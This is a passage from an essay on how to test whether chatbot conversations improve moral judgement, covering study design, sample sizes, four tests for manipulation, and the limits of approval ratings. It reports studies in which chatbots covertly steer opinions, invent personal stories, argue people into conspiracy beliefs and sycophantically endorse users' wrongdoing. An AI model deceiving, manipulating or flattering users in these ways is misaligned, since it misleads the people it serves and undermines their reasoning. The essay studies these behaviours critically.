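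If all the groups that consider the cases improve equally, talking to the chatbot helps no more than thinking alone for half an hour. If the chatbot group and the group with human partners both do better than people thinking alone, conversation helps, whether the partner is a chatbot or a person. The group that reads a neutral text shows how much scores change just because people take the test again.

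*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) illustrates what goes wrong without such groups. More than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after a chatbot argued against it. The researchers caution that they can't attribute the reversals specifically to the chatbot, because nobody heard counterarguments from a person. Some people would probably have changed their minds without hearing any counterarguments. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 54% of participants crossed the midpoint on at least one of the six dilemmas between the first test and the second.

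The best model for comparing AI with human partners comes from research on political persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that kept to a non-political topic. In one experiment, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

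The AI also wrote far more than the debaters, averaging 294 words per reply to their 54, and it replied almost instantly while they took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Likewise, if a chatbot improved moral judgement more than a human partner did, the reason might be that it wrote more. That wouldn't matter to someone choosing between the two as they are, but a tester who wanted to know whether the chatbot's questions were better should limit how much it writes.

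The tester would also need many human partners. With only three, one unusually patient listener could raise the group's average.

### Unseen cases and later tests

If the employee discusses the manager's promotion of his relative with the system for an hour, she will probably say more about it afterwards. A tester wants to find transfer, which is improvement on cases she never discussed with the system. For example, she might be better at judging a head teacher who gives his friend's company a contract, or a doctor who moves a neighbour up the waiting list.

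Lyu and colleagues tested something like this in their second experiment. After the dilemmas, participants said how much they agreed with eleven policies, including freer abortion, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists, and how likely they were to vote for each. The chatbots had not discussed any of these policies. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with ten of them and willingness to vote for all eleven, by raising people's D scores. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect through U scores.

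These are indirect effects, calculated in two steps. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the rule-based chatbot raised D and how much lower support for each policy was among people with higher D scores, then multiplied the two. For freer abortion, this gave an estimated fall in support of about half a point on a seven-point scale. Random assignment supports only the first step. People with high D scores may be more religious, for example, and oppose abortion for that reason. In that case, raising someone's D score wouldn't necessarily change her view. A simpler test of transfer would compare average support for each policy between the randomly assigned groups.

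Participants also answered the policy questions in the same session as the conversations, so the experiment didn't test whether the transfer lasted. They carried over an outlook rather than a skill. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with a stronger aversion to causing harm prefer to leave existing policies alone. Someone who becomes warier of both legal abortion and torture for that reason may or may not be judging better.

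To find out whether skill transfers to new cases, a tester could prepare two sets of cases of similar difficulty that don't come up in the conversations. Half of the participants would see set A before the conversations and set B afterwards, and the other half would do the reverse. If one set were easier, the difference would cancel out. Some cases should closely resemble the discussed ones, and others should raise the same moral issue in an unfamiliar setting. The tester could also repeat a few discussed cases to see how much of any gain is limited to those cases.

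Both April experiments stopped after two weeks, but Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Better reasoning might last longer than a changed opinion on a single policy, particularly if people keep practising, but nobody can assume this. A tester should measure judgement right after the conversations, after a few weeks, and after at least six months.

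### Registering the plan

A trial with four groups, three later tests and several scores per test offers many opportunities to find a difference by chance. If the groups did not differ and the researcher made ten independent comparisons, the probability that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is about 40%. The researcher could then report that comparison as though it had been the main one planned from the start. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) cites work in which flexible analysis of this kind raised the risk of a false positive from 5% to over 30%.

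The usual protection is to register the plan before collecting any data, by depositing a dated copy where others can read it. Lyu and colleagues registered both of their experiments in October 2024. They say in the paper that they mistakenly specified an analysis for the second experiment that didn't suit the data. Readers can check what they changed and decide whether it matters. Teng and colleagues don't mention registering a plan, so readers can't tell whether they chose to split the ratings by direction before or after seeing the results.

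The plan for a test of moral judgement should name one main score, one main comparison and one date for measuring the score. For example, the tester might compare the chatbot group with the people who thought alone, using their rubric scores on unseen cases after six months. The plan should also fix the rubric, the rules for excluding people and how to handle dropouts. The tester can still explore the rest of the data, as long as they report which results came from exploring.

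### How many people to recruit

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect the tester wants to detect. *Sample Size Justification* recommends starting from the smallest effect of interest. For a cheap tool that millions of people might use, d = 0.2 is a reasonable choice. At that size, a random person from the chatbot group would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

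Planning for the much larger effects that Lyu and colleagues found would be a mistake. Their chatbots argued consistently for one outlook, and participants then judged the same dilemmas they had discussed. Improving how people reason about unfamiliar cases is harder than producing effects under those conditions.

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5% threshold, the standard approximation is:

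people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With d = 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people per group. Brysbaert gives 100 per group for d = 0.4, which fits, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Some participants will drop out. If they do so at the same rate as in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, 21.25%, each group has to start with 498 people (392 / 0.7875) to end with 392. That makes 996 people for two groups and 1,992 for all four. A follow-up after six months would probably lose more people than one after two weeks.

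Even 1,992 recruits are enough only if there is one main comparison. If comparing the chatbot group with each of the other three groups is equally important, a standard correction for three tests raises the requirement to about 524 people per group, or roughly 2,700 recruits in all.

A much smaller trial would be hard to learn from. With 62 people per group, about the size of the groups in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 is only about one in five. A significant result would also overstate the effect, because with groups that small, an observed difference has to be about 0.35 or more to reach significance, which is nearly twice the real effect. Brysbaert warns against using small pilot studies to estimate effects for similar reasons.

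Taking people's first scores into account can make the analysis of a randomised trial more efficient, as Bouka and colleagues note, so the tester could get the same precision with fewer people. If first and final scores had a correlation of 0.7, the trial would need only about half as many people, or 200 per group before allowing for dropouts. But the correlation would probably be lower when the final test uses unseen cases. At 0.4, the trial would need about 329 per group. If the budget can't cover that many, it would be better to drop the human partners, who are the most expensive part of the trial, than to run all four groups with too few people in each.

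## Telling reasoned change from manipulation

A large, well-run trial could show that talking to the chatbot changed the employee's judgement, but not how. She may have thought about an argument and found it convincing, accepted the chatbot's view on trust, or given way to guilt or flattery. Before calling the change an improvement, a tester needs some idea of which of these happened.

### What makes influence manipulative

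Rational persuasion gives a person reasons, and works because she weighs them and finds them good. Manipulation influences her by bypassing her capacity to weigh reasons. If the chatbot says that a manager who decides on a relative's career has a conflict of interest, the employee can ask herself whether that is true and how much it matters. Repeatedly telling her that any decent person would be furious, by contrast, works best when she doesn't stop to think.

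Deception also counts as manipulation. If the chatbot falsely tells her that the manager never advertised the job, she may reason well from that claim and still reach a conclusion she would reject if she knew the truth. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the worry that AI could undermine people's autonomy by deceiving them or by bypassing their rational capacities.

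This definition doesn't depend on the influencer's motives or on whether the conclusion is right. Suppose a colleague sincerely believes that the promotion was unjust and wants the best for the employee. He waits until she is exhausted, reminds her that her father once lost a job to the boss's nephew, and tells her she will never forgive herself if she keeps quiet. Everything he says may be true, and perhaps she should complain, but he has still manipulated her if he got her to do it by making her too upset to consider the case.

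An appeal to emotion is manipulative if the feeling stops her from looking any further, but not if it draws her attention to something relevant. The same memory could also help her understand what the other candidates lost.

A chatbot can manipulate people without any motive if its training has favoured manipulative phrases. A dishonest speaker can also offer a good reason, and Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) point out in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people can rationally change their minds because of something a liar said, as long as they judge the reason for themselves.

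Deference is different from both persuasion and manipulation. Most people who believe there are more than four phases of matter have sensibly taken a physicist's word for it, but many philosophers find it odd to believe eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor says so. The employee might have good grounds for trusting the chatbot, but if she merely defers to it, she hasn't learned to judge the next case. And if it sounds far more certain than it should, her deference begins to look like the result of manipulation.

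A tester can't detect manipulation from the size of the change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. When a chatbot openly challenged people's position in a single conversation, their views shifted by 0.36. The secret version is closer to manipulation, but its effect was about a tenth as large, partly because four in ten users never saw the subject mentioned.

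A tester can get better evidence of how a change in judgement came about by reversing the argument, varying the reasons, disclosing the steering, and comparing the change with what balanced human discussion produces. Each of these four tests can mislead, so a tester should use them together.

### Reversing the argument

In the first test, the chatbot argues to a random half of the participants that the promotion was wrong, and to the rest that it was acceptable. The two versions should be equally long, friendly and well argued. If both groups' views shift equally far toward the side they heard, the shift reflects the chatbot's ability to argue rather than the merits of the case. In the Hong Kong experiment, a chatbot also argued both sides, but each participant's first rating determined which side they heard.

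In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) randomly assigned 1,269 participants to read a ChatGPT answer either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had given both answers in December 2022, when researchers varied the wording of the question. Participants then judged whether it is right to push a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. Of those who read the argument for the sacrifice, 70% judged that pushing the stranger was right, compared with 27% of those who read the argument against it.

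The gap of 43 percentage points shows that many people's verdicts depended on which answer they happened to see. But Krügel and colleagues had no group that judged without advice, so one of the two answers could account for most of the gap.

A chatbot can move people's judgements in either direction without manipulating them. When a question is hard, there are good reasons on both sides, and a sensible person who hears only one side will lean towards it. Movement in both directions is stronger evidence of manipulation when one side has a much weaker case. Suppose the manager had taken a bribe to promote his relative. A chatbot that could make people excuse this as easily as condemn it would be much more worrying.

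Something like this has happened with factual beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The model could talk people into believing such theories.

Unequal shifts in people's answers can also mislead. In one study, Landes and colleagues asked 490 people in the UK about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer online who would pay $300. Participants then saw an AI's advice and answered again on a 100-point scale. By the study's estimates, selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, while altruistic advice moved them only 6 to 11 points the other way.

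In a later study of the same kind, people's first answers were at 25 on a scale from −50 to 50, well towards the altruistic end, which left more room to move towards selfishness than towards altruism. A shift towards selfishness therefore doesn't show that the selfish option had better reasons behind it.

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the imbalance even went in opposite directions. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income more than opponents (0.42 against 0.22 standard deviations), but the secret campaign moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 against 0.022). Arguments for basic income had been easier to slip into the chatbot's everyday conversations than arguments against it. These comparisons weren't planned, but they show how much the result of a reversal can depend on delivery. A tester should have people who don't know the purpose of the study rate the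 arguments on each side, and should choose cases that participants initially rate near the middle of the scale.

### Varying the reasons

Someone who changes her mind because of reasons should be persuaded more by good reasons than by bad ones. To test this, the researcher separately varies the chatbot's verdict, whether the chatbot justifies it, and how good the justification is. One participant might read only "the promotion was wrong". Another would read the same verdict with a point about the conflict of interest, and a third would read it with an irrelevant argument. Other participants would read the opposite verdict in the same three forms.

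Landes and colleagues came close to this design in a study of 663 people. All of them saw an AI recommend the selfish option in an everyday dilemma. A third also got plausible reasons for it, such as what an extra $100 could pay for. Another third got a neutral restatement of the dilemma after the recommendation. The rest got absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

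The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away. The good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if it does.

Krügel and colleagues found much the same with the trolley problem. When they removed ChatGPT's arguments and left only its verdict, 77% of participants advised to sacrifice one person endorsed the sacrifice, compared with 23% of those advised against it. This gap was at least as large as when the arguments were included. Attributing the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT also made little difference.

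These are the best results so far on deference, and they cast doubt on the hope that a chatbot's explanations will teach people to reason. Another possible explanation is that a bare verdict prompted people to think of the reasons themselves, so the written arguments added nothing new. The reasons in these dilemmas are obvious, since everyone knows that $300 is more than $200 and that five deaths are worse than one.

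The study by Landes and colleagues could also have missed a small benefit. Judging from their averages, answers moved about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. They chose their sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, and this difference is probably smaller.

The study with 490 people did rule out one simple kind of deference, in which people follow advisers with a good record. The AI first answered a few practice questions, either sensibly or terribly. For example, when asked about teammates who did no work, the bad version recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this version very poorly, but both versions then gave the same advice on the moral dilemma, and it influenced people about as much from either one. The employee may therefore know that a chatbot is unreliable and still go along with its next answer.

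*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that reasons did make a difference. The researchers asked people in Russia to answer 18 moral dilemmas aloud, either after an AI had answered or on a video call with six other people, four of whom answered first. The others on the call were actors, and the "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, the AI and the actors gave answers that went against common moral norms. For one group, the AI added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

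Participants conformed significantly more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that gave only verdicts (d = 0.80), and about as much as to the six people. In the group with human partners, 56% of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote privately, compared with under 3% in either AI group. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people who heard the AI's reasons had really changed their judgements, while the others were mostly going along with the group in public.

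This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. Matching private answers show that participants weren't just being polite to a machine, but people who deferred to the AI would also give its answer in private. One participant supposed that the AI "probably has all these moral norms uploaded into him", which sounds like trust in an authority. No group in the experiment heard irrelevant reasons in the same philosophical style, so the style alone may have persuaded people.

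The study was also small, with 165 people across four groups, and its conformity score is hard to interpret. The score measures conformity as closeness to a set of reference answers, but the paper describes those answers as coming from the control group, who heard no one else's answers. Presumably the reference answers were instead the opposite of what the control group tended to say.

If the result holds up, it may still be compatible with the other two. Selling a laptop for more money and saving five lives are both easy to understand, so a recommendation seems reasonable even without an explanation. When the AI in the Russian study gave a strange verdict without explanation, some participants thought it needed more training. Participants may have needed a reason to accept such a verdict. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by varying how strange the verdict is.

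A better version of the reasons test would use cases in which the decisive reason isn't obvious, and bad arguments that sound respectable, since few people need protection from absurd ones. In the promotion case, the chatbot might say that "integrity is the foundation of every modern organisation", which is no reason to condemn this particular decision. If that changed people's judgements as much as the point about the conflict of interest, they would be responding to how an argument sounds rather than to whether it supports the conclusion.

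### Disclosing the steering

The third test checks for reflective endorsement. The tester reveals how the chatbot steered the conversation and asks whether the person stands by her new view. The employee might learn that the chatbot had instructions to make her condemn the promotion and to leave out anything in the manager's favour. If she then withdraws her new judgement, it probably depended on her not knowing about the steering.

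Some researchers have told people in advance that an AI may try to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave participants a general warning before a conversation and also told some of them the model's specific motives. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one group learned that the chatbot was an AI, and another also learned that it intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion and seems to have made people argue back. Of those told about the intent, 15.5% used phrases such as "not convinced" at least once, compared with 7.5% of those told only that they were talking to an AI.

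Warnings of this kind may protect users, but they are less useful for judging a change that has already happened. They alter the conversation, and a person made suspicious by a warning may reject good arguments along with bad ones. A smaller effect after a warning therefore doesn't show that the original effect came from manipulation.

To judge a past change, a tester has to make the disclosure afterwards. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rate their belief again after a conversation, learn about the chatbot's hidden incentive, evaluate its advice again and report whether their opinion has changed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) applies this to a practical decision. Participants choose a book with an AI's help, learn which products were sponsored, and can keep the book or take cash instead. Similarly, a tester could ask the employee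 after the disclosure whether she still wants to send the complaint she drafted with the chatbot.

The conspiracy study went further, for ethical reasons. It told people that the AI may have used false information, then had a fresh model read the whole conversation and rebut each false claim. This is a good way to undo harm, but participants gave their third rating only after both steps, so that rating can't show the effect of the disclosure alone. To measure that, a tester should also ask for a rating between the two steps.

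People can also reject or keep a change for poor reasons. The employee may be so annoyed about the trick that she rejects a sound point about conflicts of interest, or she may stand by her new view because she doesn't want to admit that a machine fooled her. The tester could reveal the steering to a random half of the participants and ask the other half to reconsider without being told. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of being asked again.

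A more serious difficulty is that people often don't know why they changed their minds. In the last study by Landes and colleagues, most participants said the AI hadn't affected their answer, although answers had moved on average. Those who saw good reasons were more likely to say they had rethought the matter, but their answers hadn't moved significantly further than those of people who saw none.

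Krügel and colleagues found a similar gap between people's explanations and their behaviour. Participants who followed an argument from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible (4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6) than those who followed the same argument from a "moral advisor" (3.79). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people who knew they had followed a mere chatbot needed to believe its argument was good. If so, the employee may sincerely stand by her change because of an explanation she made up afterwards. Her endorsement counts for more if the reasons test has also shown that better arguments change people's judgements more.

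### Comparing with human deliberation

The last test uses balanced discussion among people as a benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues took their benchmark from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers again. Hewitt and colleagues take it as a first sign that an AI's influence is acceptable if conversations with it change people's views in the same directions as deliberation does.

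The study used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants and 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, climate, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. Then 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel. The instructions presented the model as a discussion partner and didn't tell it to persuade anyone.

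Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the AI conversations too. The association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = .02) and the questions about chatbots (p = .01). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects, though participants enjoyed some much more than others.

But the polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while talking to an AI barely changed it (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be the reason, but they didn't test this. An AI can therefore match the average effect of deliberation without giving people the experience of serious disagreement.

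The benchmark depends mainly on the assumption that opinions in deliberative polls change mostly because of good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion. Its creators, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, state this assumption in their Cosmos Institute post, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* It is reasonable, since the organisers of these polls work hard to keep the materials balanced. But group discussion also puts pressure on people, as the gap between spoken and written answers in the Russian experiment shows, although participants there faced six people who all agreed.

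Both processes might also share a bias. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and language models learn from a great deal of expert writing. If both favoured the same side on climate policy, people would move in the same direction whether or not they had reasoned well. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model might move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern, but don't want developers to train models to maximise the correlation.

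The opposite mistake is also possible, because an AI could give people better information than the poll did, leading them to a different conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating such cases individually. They also note that polls go out of date and that all their participants were American.

Nobody has run a deliberative poll about the employee's manager. A tester could run a small one in which groups read a briefing that the manager's defenders and critics had written together, then discuss the promotion. The reasons people gave afterwards would be worth comparing, as well as their verdicts.

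### A hard case: conversations about transgender rights

The tests matter more when people disagree about whether a change is an improvement than when they largely agree, as they do that nepotism is bad. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tried to increase support for transgender rights with a short AI conversation. Many supporters will call the resulting shift moral progress, while many opponents will say that a machine talked people into a political position.

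In November 2024, Crabtree and colleagues randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to either a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o or no conversation. Everyone had first filled in a questionnaire about how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as an expert persuader and frame its case in terms of each person's values. For example, it might cite the position of medical associations to someone who valued authority, or talk about families standing together to someone who valued loyalty.

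Straight after the conversation, the chatbot group was more supportive than the other group on all four measures. For example, its average warmth towards transgender people was 4 to 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. A week later, none of the estimates that adjusted for dropouts was statistically significant. Dropouts may also have inflated the immediate effect, because 12.2% of the chatbot group left before the first measurement, compared with 1.5% of the other group.

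Crabtree and colleagues cite scholars who regard persuasion that promotes inclusion and tolerance as legitimate, and even necessary, in a democracy. This defends the aim, but the method needs its own defence because a well-meant conversation can still manipulate people.

The experiment had no reversed version, in which GPT-4o would argue against some of the same policies with a random half of the participants, using the same warmth and attention to their values. If support fell as much as it had risen, the original shift would be very weak evidence of which side was right. If support rose more easily than it fell, the supporting side might have the better reasons, or the model might be better at arguing that side. The second explanation is plausible, since Crabtree and colleagues mention the liberal bias of language models. Blind ratings of the arguments would help to distinguish the two.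 Testers would have to correct any false claims afterwards, because the reversed version could increase hostility towards a group that already faces discrimination.

The reasons test is harder to apply, because the experiment didn't include a group that got a generic message. Conversations that fitted a participant's values better were followed by larger immediate gains, but the researchers didn't assign the degree of fit at random. Even if the fit caused the gains, an argument from loyalty, for example, may help a person see a reason she can appreciate, or it may only use a word she reacts to. A tester could give some groups the same facts and vary only the framing, and give another group the friendly tone with no argument.

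The clearest problem is that the chatbot's instructions allowed for simulated personal stories. In a related study, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025) gave a chatbot sample lines for persuading people about access to restrooms, including "I have a friend named Jamie who is transgender" and a story about a cousin. A chatbot has no friends or cousins, so if a listener changes her mind because she believes Jamie is real, the chatbot has deceived her, even if the story accurately describes other people's lives. A tester should search the transcripts for such stories and compare otherwise similar conversations with and without them.

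Crabtree and colleagues don't report telling participants about the steering and asking them to reconsider. A disclosure test would need to tell one group that the chatbot's goal was to increase their support, another that it had used their questionnaire answers, and a third that its personal stories were invented. Someone might not mind the goal but strongly object to the invented stories. The tester would have to do this on the day of the conversation, because the change in support may be gone a week later.

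None of the twelve topics that Hewitt and colleagues used was about transgender rights, so a proper benchmark needs a new deliberative poll, with transgender people and sceptics in the groups and experts whom both sides accept. Agreeing on the briefing materials would be difficult, and anyone who thought them biased would reject the benchmark. The obvious alternative is deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers have long, non-judgemental conversations on people's doorsteps. Crabtree and colleagues modelled their chatbot on it and cite an earlier study in which canvassing's effects on prejudice against transgender people lasted at least three months. But canvassers are trying to persuade, so matching them would only show that the AI persuades in a similar way.

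The experiment shows that a chatbot can briefly increase support, but not how much of the increase came from good reasons. Better evidence on that wouldn't settle the argument about transgender rights, but it could change what each side can fairly say about the method. A supporter could welcome the new attitudes and still object to how the chatbot produced them if the effect depended on invented stories. If the effect passed all four tests, an opponent could still think the participants were wrong, but would have much less reason to say the chatbot had manipulated them.

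## Why users' approval is a poor measure

Testing for manipulation takes far more work than asking the employee whether the chatbot's advice was good. AI advice on moral questions gets high ratings in published studies, so a company that relied on such ratings could easily conclude that its chatbot was improving people's judgement.

### High marks for AI advice

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that some of it came from an AI. They found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally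 nuanced.

The AI faced an easier comparison in an earlier experiment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short answers about why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4 and the other from an undergraduate. Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, although the researchers had picked the best answers from 68 students. The preference was widespread but mild. On average across the ten qualities in the questionnaire, the typical participant favoured GPT-4 in only 1.4 more pairs than they favoured the student.

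GPT-4's answers were also about a quarter longer. When participants learned that a computer had written half of the answers, most could tell which ones, and 70% mentioned word choice as a difference and 70% mentioned length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the answers' perceived moral superiority to their style.

The Wharton study that found people reluctant to take ethical advice from a computer dealt with style more carefully. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, then had it answer 20 dilemmas from his column. Their first set of raters included 69 business students and 17 ethics experts (academics and clergy). They rated the AI's advice and Appiah's as equally useful on a seven-point scale.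 Raters asked to choose between the two picked the AI's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them made these choices, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

In the main experiment, with 642 people, one group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI for 27% of the dilemmas. A second group read both pieces of advice, with labels showing who wrote each, and found the AI's more useful 47% of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and found the AI's more useful 54% of the time. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 27% to 47% may partly reflect the change of question, since preferring an adviser isn't the same as finding a text useful. But the second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so about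 seven percentage points of approval depended on the label.

### What the ratings leave out

These studies show that many readers find AI advice sensible and useful. Many of the raters didn't know the advice came from an AI, so enthusiasm for AI can't explain the result. A company needs to know this because people would probably not learn much from a chatbot they found useless.

A rating of advice reflects both its substance and how well it is written. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch says a persuasive person could convince him that their ethical advice was good. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which The Decoder says could explain part of its advantage. Imitating Appiah's style reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and Meincke and colleagues say their raters judged the advice and the writing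 together.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a different objection in the same Scientific American article. A rater who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the average of many quick reactions over Appiah's judgement. A majority of raters therefore can't settle which advice was better, especially on dilemmas where thoughtful people disagree, though this doesn't show that Appiah's was better.

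Ratings may also favour advice that matches what people already believe. In a Knowledge at Wharton article, Appiah attributes the AI's success to its persuasiveness and its finding a "cultural average". Advice near the average opinion should please the average rater in any society, including one in which most people accept slavery. Similarly, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people rated intuitive health recommendations as more credible than counterintuitive ones, whether the adviser was a nurse or an AI. The employee would probably give a reminder about her cousin a low rating, even if she needed it.

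All these raters were also judging somebody else's problem, so they had no reason to want a particular answer. Nobody measured whether reading the advice had improved their own moral judgement. The employee would have a reason to want a particular answer if she had mocked the newly promoted relative in front of the team and then asked the chatbot whether she was out of line.

### Flattering replies to people in a quarrel

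The best evidence against using approval as a measure comes from research on people in that position. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first examined how often AI systems side with the user. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 requests and statements, and used another model to classify whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

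They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be an average of three differences in percentage points:

- On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time and people did so 39% of the time, a difference of 48 points.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers had chosen only posts whose writers the forum had voted to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero.
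- On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Counting only the replies that took a clear side makes the problem look more common than it was. The typical model's rate was based on about 885 of its replies to 3,027 questions for general advice, and about 1,432 of its replies to 6,560 statements for harmful acts. The models therefore seem to have avoided giving a clear verdict, rather than approving, in most cases.

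A common objection is that the human baseline depends heavily on Reddit, whose users may be harsher than other people or have unusual norms. Cheng, Lee and colleagues accept this limitation, but report that the results held up when they used judgements from paid online workers. Choosing only posts whose writers were in the wrong creates a separate problem. A model that answered at random would also side with about half of these writers, so the 51% figure shows frequent disagreement with the forum but not, by itself, a bias towards the user. The gap on general advice is better evidence of bias.

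Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three registered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. In all three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned which kind of reply each person got.

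The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, after the flattering replies than after the critical ones.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
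| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, flattering replies left people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends than critical replies did. These effects were smaller than in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own lives. Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

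Anyone who chose between the two chatbots by users' ratings would have picked the flattering one in all three experiments. That would be a mistake if the user was in the wrong, as the Reddit voters thought in the first two experiments. If the employee were told that she had only been standing up for fairness, she would probably rate the advice well and not apologise to the relative.

The third experiment is harder to interpret because nobody established who had been at fault in the real quarrels. Some participants may have been right, and a critical chatbot would have misled them. The experiment also had no neutral condition, so the results can't show how much of each gap came from flattery raising the scores and how much from criticism lowering them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as agreement.

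The argument against approval ratings holds despite both problems. Users were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so those with good and bad cases should have been spread about equally between the two groups. The flattering chatbot therefore got higher ratings because it agreed with users, not because its users had better cases.

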